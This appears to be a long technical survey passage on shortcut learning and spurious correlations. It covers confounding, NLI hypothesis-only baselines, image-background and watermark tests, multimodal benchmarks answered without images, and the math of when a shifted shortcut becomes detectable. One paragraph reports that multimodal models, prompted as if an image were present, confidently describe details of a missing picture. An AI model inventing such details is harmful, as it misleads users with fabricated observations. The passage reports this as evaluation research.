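In a third state, U has moved by the same amount again, and the households are at (7, −1) and (8, 0). The pooled line predicts 0.8 and 0, which is close. A model with the correct slope of 1 and the average level of the first two states predicts 8 and 9. So the pooled line predicts well as long as U and X keep moving together, even though its slope is wrong. If X were high for some other reason while U stayed as it was in the first state, a household with X = 7 would have Y = 11, but the pooled line would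 still predict 0.8. A model with a column that tracked U could get all of these households right.

Abbavaram and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. Linear regression on X alone learned the wrong direction, as did methods designed for new environments, including IRM and Group DRO. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of X, corrected the direction, and adding a stand-in for U reduced the error further.

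They also derive a formula for two cases, one where the features cause the label and one where the label causes the features, with U affecting both:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. Ŷ is the model's prediction, φ(X) is its internal representation of the features, and E is the environment. On the right, the first term is the information the representation contains about the label within each environment, and the second is the part of the representation's information that the prediction does not use. If the formula holds, a method may lose accuracy by discarding environment-specific information.

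Their experiments on real data used eight of the same kinds of table. They averaged the results over five random hyperparameter settings for each method. The results table gives average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
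| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalizes unequal error across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The small causal sets did worst with every method, as Nastl and Hardt had found. But three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, so the advice to use all features looks safer for XGBoost than as a general rule.

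The evidence that hidden confounding is the reason is indirect. Abbavaram and colleagues found that the features, the labels and the relation between them differed across environments in all eight datasets. A hidden confounder would produce those differences, but so could other things, such as eligibility rules that directly affect who gets food stamps. Some of the estimates are also too large to be right. In seven of the datasets, the estimated information that the environment adds about the label, once the features are known, is between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no label can't carry more than 1 bit. The simulations show that hidden confounding can make non-causal columns useful, but how much of the real result it explains is still unknown.

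When a non-core feature keeps predicting the label, an evaluator can still ask what unrecorded cause it might be a proxy for, and whether the feature and that cause would still occur together where the model will be used.

### When stability is not enough

A benchmark can leave out the environment where a correlation fails. Nastl and Hardt classed health insurance as an effect of diabetes, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured. If a country gave everyone insurance, that column would have the same value for every person and couldn't help predict diabetes. Their diabetes test compares racial groups in American survey data, so it can't measure how much worse a model would perform after such a change. For a better test, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations without a researcher arranging it.

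To call a correlation spurious, an evaluator has to name a change that could plausibly happen in the model's use and would break the correlation. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible distribution, so if failing in one of them were enough, every correlation would be spurious.

An association can also do harm without changing. Suppose that on every website, 100 of each 1,000 comments mention a certain minority. Abusers target that minority, so 60 of the 100 are toxic, compared with 90 of the other 900. A filter that blocks nothing is right 85% of the time. A filter that blocks every comment mentioning the minority is right 87% of the time, on both old and new websites, but it also blocks all 40 harmless comments that mention the minority. Testing on more websites would show no drop in accuracy, because the association is equally strong on all of them. Salaudeen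 and colleagues make this argument against relying on averages, and they used their OODSelect method to find large parts of standard test sets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

Some stable associations reflect historical bias. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, so an image generator that shows only female nurses and male executives is following a real pattern. Bell and Wang argue that people could still fairly criticize it for reinforcing stereotypes. They also mention Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which ranked women lower because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. Collecting data from more companies with the same history would have made the pattern look more reliable.

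Whether using gender is a fault here depends on what the model is for. A labour economist estimating how many nurses in a region are women should use the association, but an employer deciding whom to interview should not, even if it predicts past hiring perfectly. That is a judgement about how to treat people, so a higher OOD score doesn't change it.

### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

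Researchers often use the word "spurious" without saying which of these objections they mean. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and sorted the reasons they found for considering a correlation undesirable. A paper could contain more than one reason.

| Reason | Papers | A model should use only correlations that |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold on unseen data |
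| Relevance | 104 (36%) | bear on the task |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | do no social or ethical harm |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use for the same task |

Only 12 papers relied on the statistical definition of a spurious correlation as one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang apply the four reasons to the metal markers in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays. The answers can differ widely, as they do for chest drains.

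Whether a feature is relevant depends on how the task is worded. A chest drain is good evidence if the task is to find X-rays of patients who have had a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), but it is irrelevant if the task is to find signs of a pneumothorax in the lung itself. Datasets rarely make clear which kind of task is intended. Bell and Wang show an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish, a tench. The only correct label is "tench", which makes the person irrelevant to the task, although the photographer probably thought the person mattered.

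The association between chest drains and collapsed lungs generalizes to some settings but not others. Results on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert suggest that it holds across hospitals. It breaks down if a hospital uses the model on patients' first X-rays, before anyone has inserted a drain. It can also mislead after successful treatment, when the lung has expanded again but the drain is still in place.

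Human-likeness is the least helpful of the four here. Radiologists notice drains and know what they are for, so a model that uses one behaves rather like a person. But a radiologist would also look for the edge of the collapsed lung, and would not diagnose a pneumothorax from the drain alone. To judge how human-like the model is, an evaluator would need to know how it combines the two clues, which is harder to measure than accuracy. People may also want a model to notice things that doctors miss. Salaudeen and colleagues mention that AI systems can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that no human has yet been able to see.

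The clearest objection to a model that relies on drains is that it can cause harm, because it will tend to miss untreated patients, who are in the most danger. This objection holds even if the model's average accuracy is the same in every hospital. It is much weaker if a researcher only wants to search an archive for old cases, since missing an X-ray would then endanger nobody.

An evaluator who says only that the drain is "spurious" could mean any of these things, and each requires different evidence. Data from a second hospital can help assess generalizability, but they are of little use for assessing harm unless someone separates the patients with drains from those without.

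### Writing the fault down before the test

The evaluator can avoid this confusion by writing a short specification before seeing any scores. For the chest drain it might read:

- Shortcut: a visible chest drain, which the model may treat as evidence of a pneumothorax.
- Deployment in which it could fail: an emergency department, where the model reads each patient's first X-ray and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. Few of these patients have a drain yet.
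- Who bears the harm: patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who wait longer because the model ranks their X-rays too low.
- Score that counts as failure: the model finds fewer than 90% of pneumothoraces in patients without drains, at a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of the other patients without drains.

The percentages here are only examples. Clinicians should choose the actual ones based on how long patients wait now and how many false alarms the radiologists can handle. They should choose before the test, because it is easy to find a reason to accept 84% after seeing it.

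The last line also has to specify the right group of patients. If a hospital had required an AUC of 0.85 from the model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the model would have passed on the full test set, with 0.87, but failed, with 0.77, on patients without a drain, the ones it was meant to help.

The evaluator can also use the specification to work out how much data the test needs. With 200 pneumothorax cases without drains, a measured detection rate of 92% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it would not show whether the true rate is above 90%. The evaluator would have to find more cases or state in advance how to treat a result that close to the threshold.

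A hospital that wanted to use the same model to count last year's pneumothoraces would need a different specification. The drain would help with the count, and the main danger would be a change in practice. If doctors began using drains more often for fluid around the lung, the model might count those patients too. A wrong total would harm whoever used it to plan staffing or budgets, and an error of perhaps 5% in the yearly count would be treated as a failure.

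## Testing whether a shortcut works in the test set

An evaluator who suspects a shortcut, such as the chest drain, needs to find out whether drains predict a collapsed lung in the test data and whether the model relies on them. These questions need different experiments, but researchers have often treated evidence about the data as evidence about the model.

### Predicting the label from the shortcut alone

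The evaluator can train a model that sees only the suspected shortcut, called a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the steps. The evaluator chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. For a robustness benchmark, the evaluator would score the model on the training environments, the ID test set and the OOD test set. If the model does well on the OOD test set, the shortcut still works there.

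A shortcut works in the test set if it predicts the labels better than a predictor with no input. Suppose a second hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. Drains appear in 80 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. The rule "a drain means a collapsed lung" is right 93.5% of the time, compared with 90% for answering "no" every time. The AUC is more informative, at 0.875 for the rule and 0.5 for guessing. This check requires only a record of which X-rays show a drain, not a neural network.

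The best-known results come from natural language inference. The task is to classify whether a hypothesis must be true given a premise (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or could be true or false (neutral). For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always outputs the most common label.

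Two groups tested this with classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network.

| Test data | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
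|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The last row is an out-of-distribution test, and the shortcut works almost as well there. The simple classifier beat always guessing the most common label by 18.5 points on familiar genres and by 17.1 on new ones. The new genres changed what the sentences were about, but the workers were still doing the same job with the same habits.

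Gururangan and colleagues call the traces of these habits annotation artifacts. To contradict a premise quickly, workers added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose, and these sentences tended to be longer. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because in their example two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors".

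In the same study, DIIN, one of the best models of the time, read both sentences and scored 77.0% on familiar genres and 76.5% on new ones, so it looked robust to the change of genre. But it scored only 64.1% and 64.4% on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, compared with 87.6% and 86.8% on the rest. DIIN was probably using some of the same clues as that classifier. The split can't prove this, because some examples are easy for legitimate reasons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

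Not every dataset has this problem. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and on six their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, it learned to give that label every time.

A partial-input score that drops sharply on the OOD test set is harder to interpret, because the shortcut may no longer correlate with the label, or it may still correlate but in a form the predictor doesn't recognise. For example, a drain detector trained on one hospital's X-rays might miss a different make of tube at another. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator can train a second partial-input predictor on part of the OOD data and test it on the rest. If the second predictor succeeds, the shortcut still correlates with the label in the OOD data.

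### What a low score misses and a high score leaves open

Feng and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show why a low partial-input score doesn't clear a benchmark. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
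| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. The code word in the premise or the hypothesis alone therefore gives no information about the label, but a model given both sentences can use the two code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

Real data contain milder versions of this problem. On SNLI, a classifier built on the language model BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Feng and colleagues then gave the hypothesis-only version the last noun of the premise as well, and its score rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the examples it had previously missed. One example it newly got right paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the word "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and the most similar training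 examples were about children smiling at a camera. An evaluator who had tested only the hypothesis would have missed this pattern.

A high score shows that a model could succeed by using the shortcut, but a model that sees the whole input may have learned something better. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a later language model. They chose examples whose label a simpler model had predicted correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the original premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the new one described her riding it across the Sahara. The hypothesis, that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, stayed the same but went from false to true.

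A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before the edit and get most of these examples wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples, so it was clearly using the premise. But it scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Some of the gap may arise because the edited examples are harder, but some may also come from partial reliance on the hypothesis.

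### Changing the shortcut and nothing else

To test whether a model uses a shortcut, the evaluator can change only the shortcut in the test inputs and score the model again. The difficulty is usually in changing the shortcut without also changing other parts of the input.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested whether image backgrounds work as a shortcut. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and first ran a partial-input test, training networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks scored around 40–50% on ordinary test pictures, where guessing would give 11%, so the backgrounds predicted the class in the test set.

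They then cut the objects out of the test pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set, each background came from another picture of the same class, and in the other it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets have the same cut edges and mismatched lighting, so the difference in accuracy should come mostly from the background's link to the class. One network scored 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% on same-class backgrounds and 75.6% on random ones. The estimated effect of that link is therefore 14.3 points, the gap between the two pasted sets, rather than the full 20.7-point drop from the original pictures to the random backgrounds.

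The difference was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on these nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The second group also scored only 12–21% when shown a background alone. Both groups were tested on the same pictures, so the same shortcut was available to both, but the networks trained on all of ImageNet relied on it less. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Training with finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and adding more training pictures barely affected it.

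When a network is trained on pictures with random backgrounds, the backgrounds don't help it predict the label. A network trained this way scored 17.3 points higher than an ordinarily trained one on test pictures with random backgrounds, but lower on the original test pictures.

A single background swap can also understate the problem, because most photographs have a large object in the middle. In the background experiment by Fatima and colleagues, moving the object to a corner made little difference to the standard ResNet-50. A version trained with heavier data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures) did better than the standard one on ordinary ImageNet, at 80.3% against 76.1%, but worse with a small object in the corner of a random background, at 20.0% against 27.4%. An evaluator who expects small or off-centre objects in use should include them in the test.

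Removing a cue can weaken a prediction without reversing it, so it also helps to record how much the model's score for its chosen class changes, not just whether the answer changes. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, do this with matched pairs of pictures, with and without a given cue. They discard pairs in which the editing left conspicuous traces or altered other parts of the scene.

### Adding a watermark to ImageNet

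An evaluator can also add a shortcut to images where it doesn't belong, such as the Chinese watermark found on carton images in ImageNet's training set. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) overlaid a transparent Chinese watermark on every image in ImageNet's validation set to make ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models tested, the average drop was 10.7 points.

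The average validation accuracy did not reveal this. None of the validation images of cartons has a watermark, so the network couldn't use the shortcut on them and got only 48% right. That is a warning sign, but it is easy to miss without checking the classes one by one. Cartons are one class in a thousand, so scoring 28 points below average on them lowers the overall accuracy by only about 0.03 points.

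The fall of 26.7 points probably overstates how much the network relied on the shortcut. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, which suggests that many of the new errors had another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object. Stronger evidence that the network used the shortcut is that its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88% when a watermark was added. If the mark had only covered part of the carton, accuracy would have fallen. The comparison of scripts in *Mark My Words* also supports this, since Latin and Hindi characters cover part of a picture too but had less effect.

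### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a town or country background, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to the car's right. The model has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

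The table shows test results on cars for which one or both shortcuts were misleading. Group DRO requires the shortcut's value for each training picture. The researchers supplied these values either for both shortcuts or for only one.

| Training method | ID accuracy | Points lost: wrong background | Points lost: wrong object | Points lost: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
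| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer, the model trained in the ordinary way had 28.4% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Testing one misleading shortcut at a time would have made the model look fairly robust, because it could still use the other shortcut to get the right answer.

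When Group DRO had labels only for the background, the network relied less on the background, but its reliance on the object more than doubled. The reverse happened when it had labels only for the object. Methods that infer the shortcut without labels had a similar problem. One of them, JTT, briefly trains a network to find the examples on which a shortcut fails. When that network had trained for one pass through the data, JTT reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object. After two passes, the effects were reversed. Ordinary training picks up the background first, so the shortcut such a method finds depends on how long the first network trains.

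The evidence that reducing one shortcut increases reliance on others is weaker for real photographs. On ImageNet, training with added watermarks cut the accuracy loss on watermarked pictures from 25.4 points to 5.8. Measured reliance on backgrounds hardly changed, going from 5.2 points to 5.3, though Li, Evtimov and colleagues count that as an increase. They also report that training against texture shortcuts raised the accuracy gain from adding a watermark to carton pictures from 30 points to 36, but with 50 validation pictures per class, that is a difference of three pictures. Even so, anyone who fixes one shortcut should rerun the tests for the others, including cases where several fail together.

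### Answering questions about pictures without the pictures

Many current benchmarks ask a multimodal model, which takes both text and images, to answer questions about a picture. The natural partial-input test is to withhold the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six widely used benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The medical benchmarks were among the most affected.

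That ratio needs care because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, random guessing would score 25% on average, which is 31% of the score of a model that gets 80% with the pictures.

Without the picture, the models did better when the prompt implied that one was present than when it told them there was none and asked them to guess. When the prompt implied a picture, they often confidently described details of the missing picture. An evaluator who only asks models to guess will therefore underestimate how well they can do from the text alone.

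Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test questions evidently share many textual clues. As with natural language inference, this doesn't show that the other models ignore the X-rays. An evaluator could check whether a model uses them by swapping in another patient's X-ray and seeing whether the answer changes when it should.

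A model can answer a visual question without the visual input by using general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or by using a quirk of the benchmark that it learned in training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to separate the two before a benchmark is released. They split the test questions at random into parts, usually five, train a text-only model on all but one, score it on the remaining part, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. They then compare the result with the same model's score before this training. The gain estimates how much the test set's own patterns help a model answer without the visual input.

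| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | Text-only score after training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (visual questions, including depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

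Many questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench were generated from templates, and the answers have obvious regularities. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear. MMMU has no such regularities to learn, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably because it knew the subjects. Withholding the images alone makes MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally safe, with scores of 24.2 and 25.5, but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

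A model can learn to exploit such patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). The shortcuts it learned from the templates also worked on the test scenes, which were new to it.

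A stronger text-only model might find patterns that this one missed, so the gain is a lower bound. Because the probe is trained on test answers, it can also pick up chance patterns specific to that test set, which a model trained on other data could not have learned. Random splitting can place questions about the same video in different parts, which may raise the score, so Brown and colleagues also report results with each scene's questions kept together.

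### Comparing which parts of an image matter

Some shortcuts are hard to cut out of an image or paste into one because no small patch contains them. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but not from any one small patch. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect test for such cases, called OSCAR. It compares three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict the suspected attribute (sex, for example), and a reference model trained for the original task on data in which that attribute doesn't predict the label.

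For every test image, an attribution method estimates how much each region contributed to each model's output. OSCAR ranks the regions from most to least important and takes the median rank of each region over the whole test set, which gives one ranking per model. It then asks whether the audited model and the attribute predictor favour the same regions to a degree that the reference model can't account for. The measure is a partial correlation,

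ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute),

where each e is what remains of a model's ranking after a linear regression on the reference model's ranking.

Achara and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to a real shortcut by creating one. They trained networks to detect blond hair on 10,000 CelebA faces, of which only 25 in each class broke the link between hair colour and gender. The partial correlation was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, with fluid around the lung as the label and sex as the shortcut, the correlation started at similar levels and fell towards zero.

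The same experiments show that finding an attribute inside a model isn't enough to tell how much the model relies on it. A simple classifier could read gender from the internal features of the most biased hair-colour network with an AUC of 0.982, and from those of the reference network with an AUC of 0.972. But the biased network relied on gender far more, and its worst-group accuracy was much lower.

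OSCAR's correlation is only indirect evidence that a model uses the shortcut, because two models can use the same part of a face for different reasons, and attribution methods don't always identify what a network used. Achara and colleagues also turned down the regions that OSCAR had linked to gender and turned up those linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for one network, while masks with the same values moved to other places left it at about 21%. On the X-rays, the same treatment helped one network slightly and made the other slightly worse, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the whole image.

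The method also needs labels for the attribute, enough balanced data to train the reference model, and images that are roughly aligned with one another, such as cropped faces or frontal X-rays. It would be of little use on camera-trap photographs, where the animal can be anywhere in the frame. Because it uses rankings for the whole dataset, it can miss a shortcut that matters only for a small group of patients.

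### What each result supports

An evaluator needs evidence from both columns of the table to show that a benchmark is hiding a model's reliance on a shortcut. Even then, a shortcut that has weakened but not disappeared may or may not still improve the model's score, depending on how well the model could do without it.

| Result | What it says about the data | What it says about the model |
|---|---|---|
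| A shortcut-only predictor beats the no-input score on both the ID and OOD test sets | The shortcut is preserved in the OOD test set | A model could profit from it there, but may not use it |
| The predictor does well on the ID test set and fails on the OOD one | The association has broken, or the shortcut looks different; a predictor trained on OOD data can help tell which | Nothing until someone tests the full model |
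| The predictor fails on every test set | This predictor found no usable shortcut in this part of the input; others may exist, including combinations | Nothing |
| A text-only model improves after training on other parts of the test set | The questions and answers contain learnable patterns | Another model may not know these patterns |
| A multimodal model scores well without images | Text alone is enough for many questions, through knowledge or benchmark patterns | It can answer without looking, but may still use the image when it has one |
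| Changing only the shortcut lowers accuracy by more than a control edit does | Nothing about how often the shortcut predicts the label in the original test set | It uses the shortcut |
| Changing only the shortcut has no measurable effect | Nothing | No sign of reliance under these conditions; a second shortcut may be covering for the first |
| A classifier can read the attribute from the model's internal features | Nothing about the attribute's link to the label | It represents the attribute, but may not use it for the task |
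| OSCAR finds a high partial correlation | Nothing about whether the shortcut is preserved in the OOD test set | It probably relies on cues related to the attribute; an intervention should confirm this |

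## How much a shortcut must weaken before a test can reveal it

A shortcut can lose much of its strength between training and test and still be worth using. Take a task with two yes-or-no cues and two equally common labels. The core cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data, and the two cues go wrong independently of each other. Among 1,000 training examples, we would expect these combinations:

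| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core cue right | 675 | 75 |
| Core cue wrong | 225 | 25 |

The cues disagree in 300 examples, and the shortcut is right in 225 of those. The best predictor for the training data therefore uses only the shortcut. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for a model that uses only the core cue.

If the shortcut instead agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test data, the shortcut model's accuracy falls by ten points, to 80%. The core-only model stays at 75%, so it still ranks second. It takes the lead only when the shortcut's agreement falls below 75%. At 70% agreement, the core-only model leads by five points.

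Just below that threshold, the core-only model's lead is hard to detect. At 70% agreement, a tester needs about 640 examples for the expected lead to be twice its standard error. At 74%, the expected lead is one percentage point and the tester needs about 15,000 examples.

A tester who records the shortcut's value for every example can find the problem when the shortcut has weakened much less. If the shortcut agrees with the label 80% of the time, it is wrong in 200 of every 1,000 test examples. The shortcut model gets all 200 wrong, while the core-only model gets about 150 of them right.

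### When a model blends both cues

Neural networks usually combine cues rather than relying on one, so the second example uses continuous cues. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core cue is y·m_c plus noise, and in training the shortcut is y·m_s plus noise. The two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The larger m_c or m_s is, the better that cue separates the labels.

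Given cue values x_c and x_s, the log-odds that y is +1 are 2(m_c·x_c + m_s·x_s). The best predictor in training therefore predicts +1 whenever m_c·x_c + m_s·x_s is positive, weighting each cue by its strength in training.

In the test data, the shortcut's mean changes to y·m_s'. The weighted sum now has mean y(m_c² + m_s·m_s') and variance m_c² + m_s². The predictor is right when the sum has the same sign as y, so its accuracy is

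Φ((m_c² + m_s·m_s')/√(m_c² + m_s²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A core-only model has accuracy Φ(m_c) in both training and test. If both cues have strength 1 in training, the results are:

| Shortcut's strength in the test, m_s' | Best training predictor | Core-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.414 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
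| 0 (useless) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The shortcut must lose almost 59% of its strength before the core-only model does better than a model that relies on the shortcut as heavily as in training. At the break-even point, the shortcut alone still predicts 66% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. A partial-input baseline would therefore show that the shortcut still works in the test data, even though relying on it that heavily no longer helps.

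Setting the two accuracies equal gives the break-even point for any pair of strengths:

m_s' = m_s · m_c/(m_c + √(m_c² + m_s²)).

The fraction that multiplies m_s is always less than one half, so under these assumptions a shortcut that keeps half its training strength always raises the test score of a model that uses it. A very strong shortcut has to lose more than half its strength before it stops helping. With m_c = 1, a shortcut of strength 3 breaks even at 0.72, after losing 76% of its strength. As m_s grows further, the break-even point approaches m_c, where the shortcut is only as informative as the core cue, which is the same rule as in the example with yes-or-no cues.

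The threshold is similar when the model predicts a number. In the regression example from Machlanski and colleagues, a factor s multiplies the contribution of the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. If those features contribute variance v, the expected squared error in the test is 1 + (1 − s)²v for the model with all features and 1 + s²v for the causal-only model. The two errors are equal at s = ½. Machlanski and colleagues also warn that the model that uses spurious correlations may still perform better after a small shift.

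### Well-specified splits

A training and test pair is a well-specified split if the best predictor that uses only core features does better on the OOD test data than the best predictor for the training data. In the table above, the split with m_s' = 0.7 fails this condition and the one with m_s' = 0 meets it. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues call benchmarks misspecified if their spurious correlations don't shift in a way that meaningfully affects OOD performance.

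*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives one condition for identifying reliable tests, which is that the correlations between non-causal features and the label must reverse in the test data, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. Such tests should also lack a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across models.

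The second half of the condition matters because few natural datasets will contain a full reversal. The example with two blended cues shows that "far enough" has no single value. The shortcut's signal-to-noise ratio is its mean divided by the standard deviation of its noise, so the ratio can fall because the mean shrinks or the noise grows. With both cues at strength 1, the core-only model matches the two-cue model at a ratio of 0.41 if the mean shrinks, but already at 0.58 if the noise grows. In the second case, the shortcut's mean is unchanged, but its added noise disturbs the two-cue model's answers more.

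In the yes-or-no example, the training data contain a very strong shortcut, and the split with 80% agreement is misspecified because that shortcut is still strong in the test. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes misspecified benchmarks as cases where the training data contain no incorrect associations that would harm out-of-distribution performance. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that the training data are free of shortcuts.

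### What the simple threshold leaves out

The calculation assumes that the core cue works equally well everywhere. Suppose instead that poorer X-rays at one new hospital halve the strength of both cues, while at another hospital the core cue is as clear as before but the shortcut is useless.

| Test hospital | Best training predictor, ID | Best training predictor, OOD | Core-only model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
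| Both cues half as strong | 92.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| Core cue unchanged, shortcut useless | 92.1% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The ordinary model's scores are identical at the two hospitals, but only the second hospital's data reveal the shortcut. An evaluator needs the last column to tell the two cases apart. Poorer images also make the shortcut harder to expose. Halving the core cue's strength also halves the break-even point, from 0.414 to 0.207.

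A second shortcut can hide the failure of the first. Suppose a model has a core cue and two shortcuts, all with independent noise and strength 1 in training. If one shortcut becomes useless in the test, the best training predictor still scores 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for a core-only model. The core-only model would match it only if that shortcut reversed, to a strength of about −0.27. If both shortcuts weaken together, the scores are equal when each shortcut's strength falls to 0.37, so neither has to reverse. This matches the pattern in UrbanCars, where ordinary training worked fairly well with one misleading shortcut and very badly with two.

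The definition also compares only two predictors, while real models may rely on the shortcut to any degree. Suppose the core cue keeps strength 1 and the shortcut falls from 1 in training to 0.3 in the test set. The best training predictor then scores 82.1% on the test and the core-only model scores 84.1%, so the split is well-specified. But a model that gives the shortcut 0.3 times the weight of the core cue scores higher than both, at 85.2%. Choosing the model with the highest test score would therefore favor one that still uses the shortcut. If nothing else changes, every degree of positive reliance on the shortcut lowers test accuracy only when the shortcut has become useless or reversed.

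Finally, both examples give the model unlimited training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a Colored MNIST experiment with limited data. With 500 training examples, a reference model that saw the digits in grey scored 82.0% out of distribution, compared with 69.0% for ERM. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 93.0% and 90.0%. The same kind of shift can therefore reveal a much smaller gap between two training methods when there is more training data.

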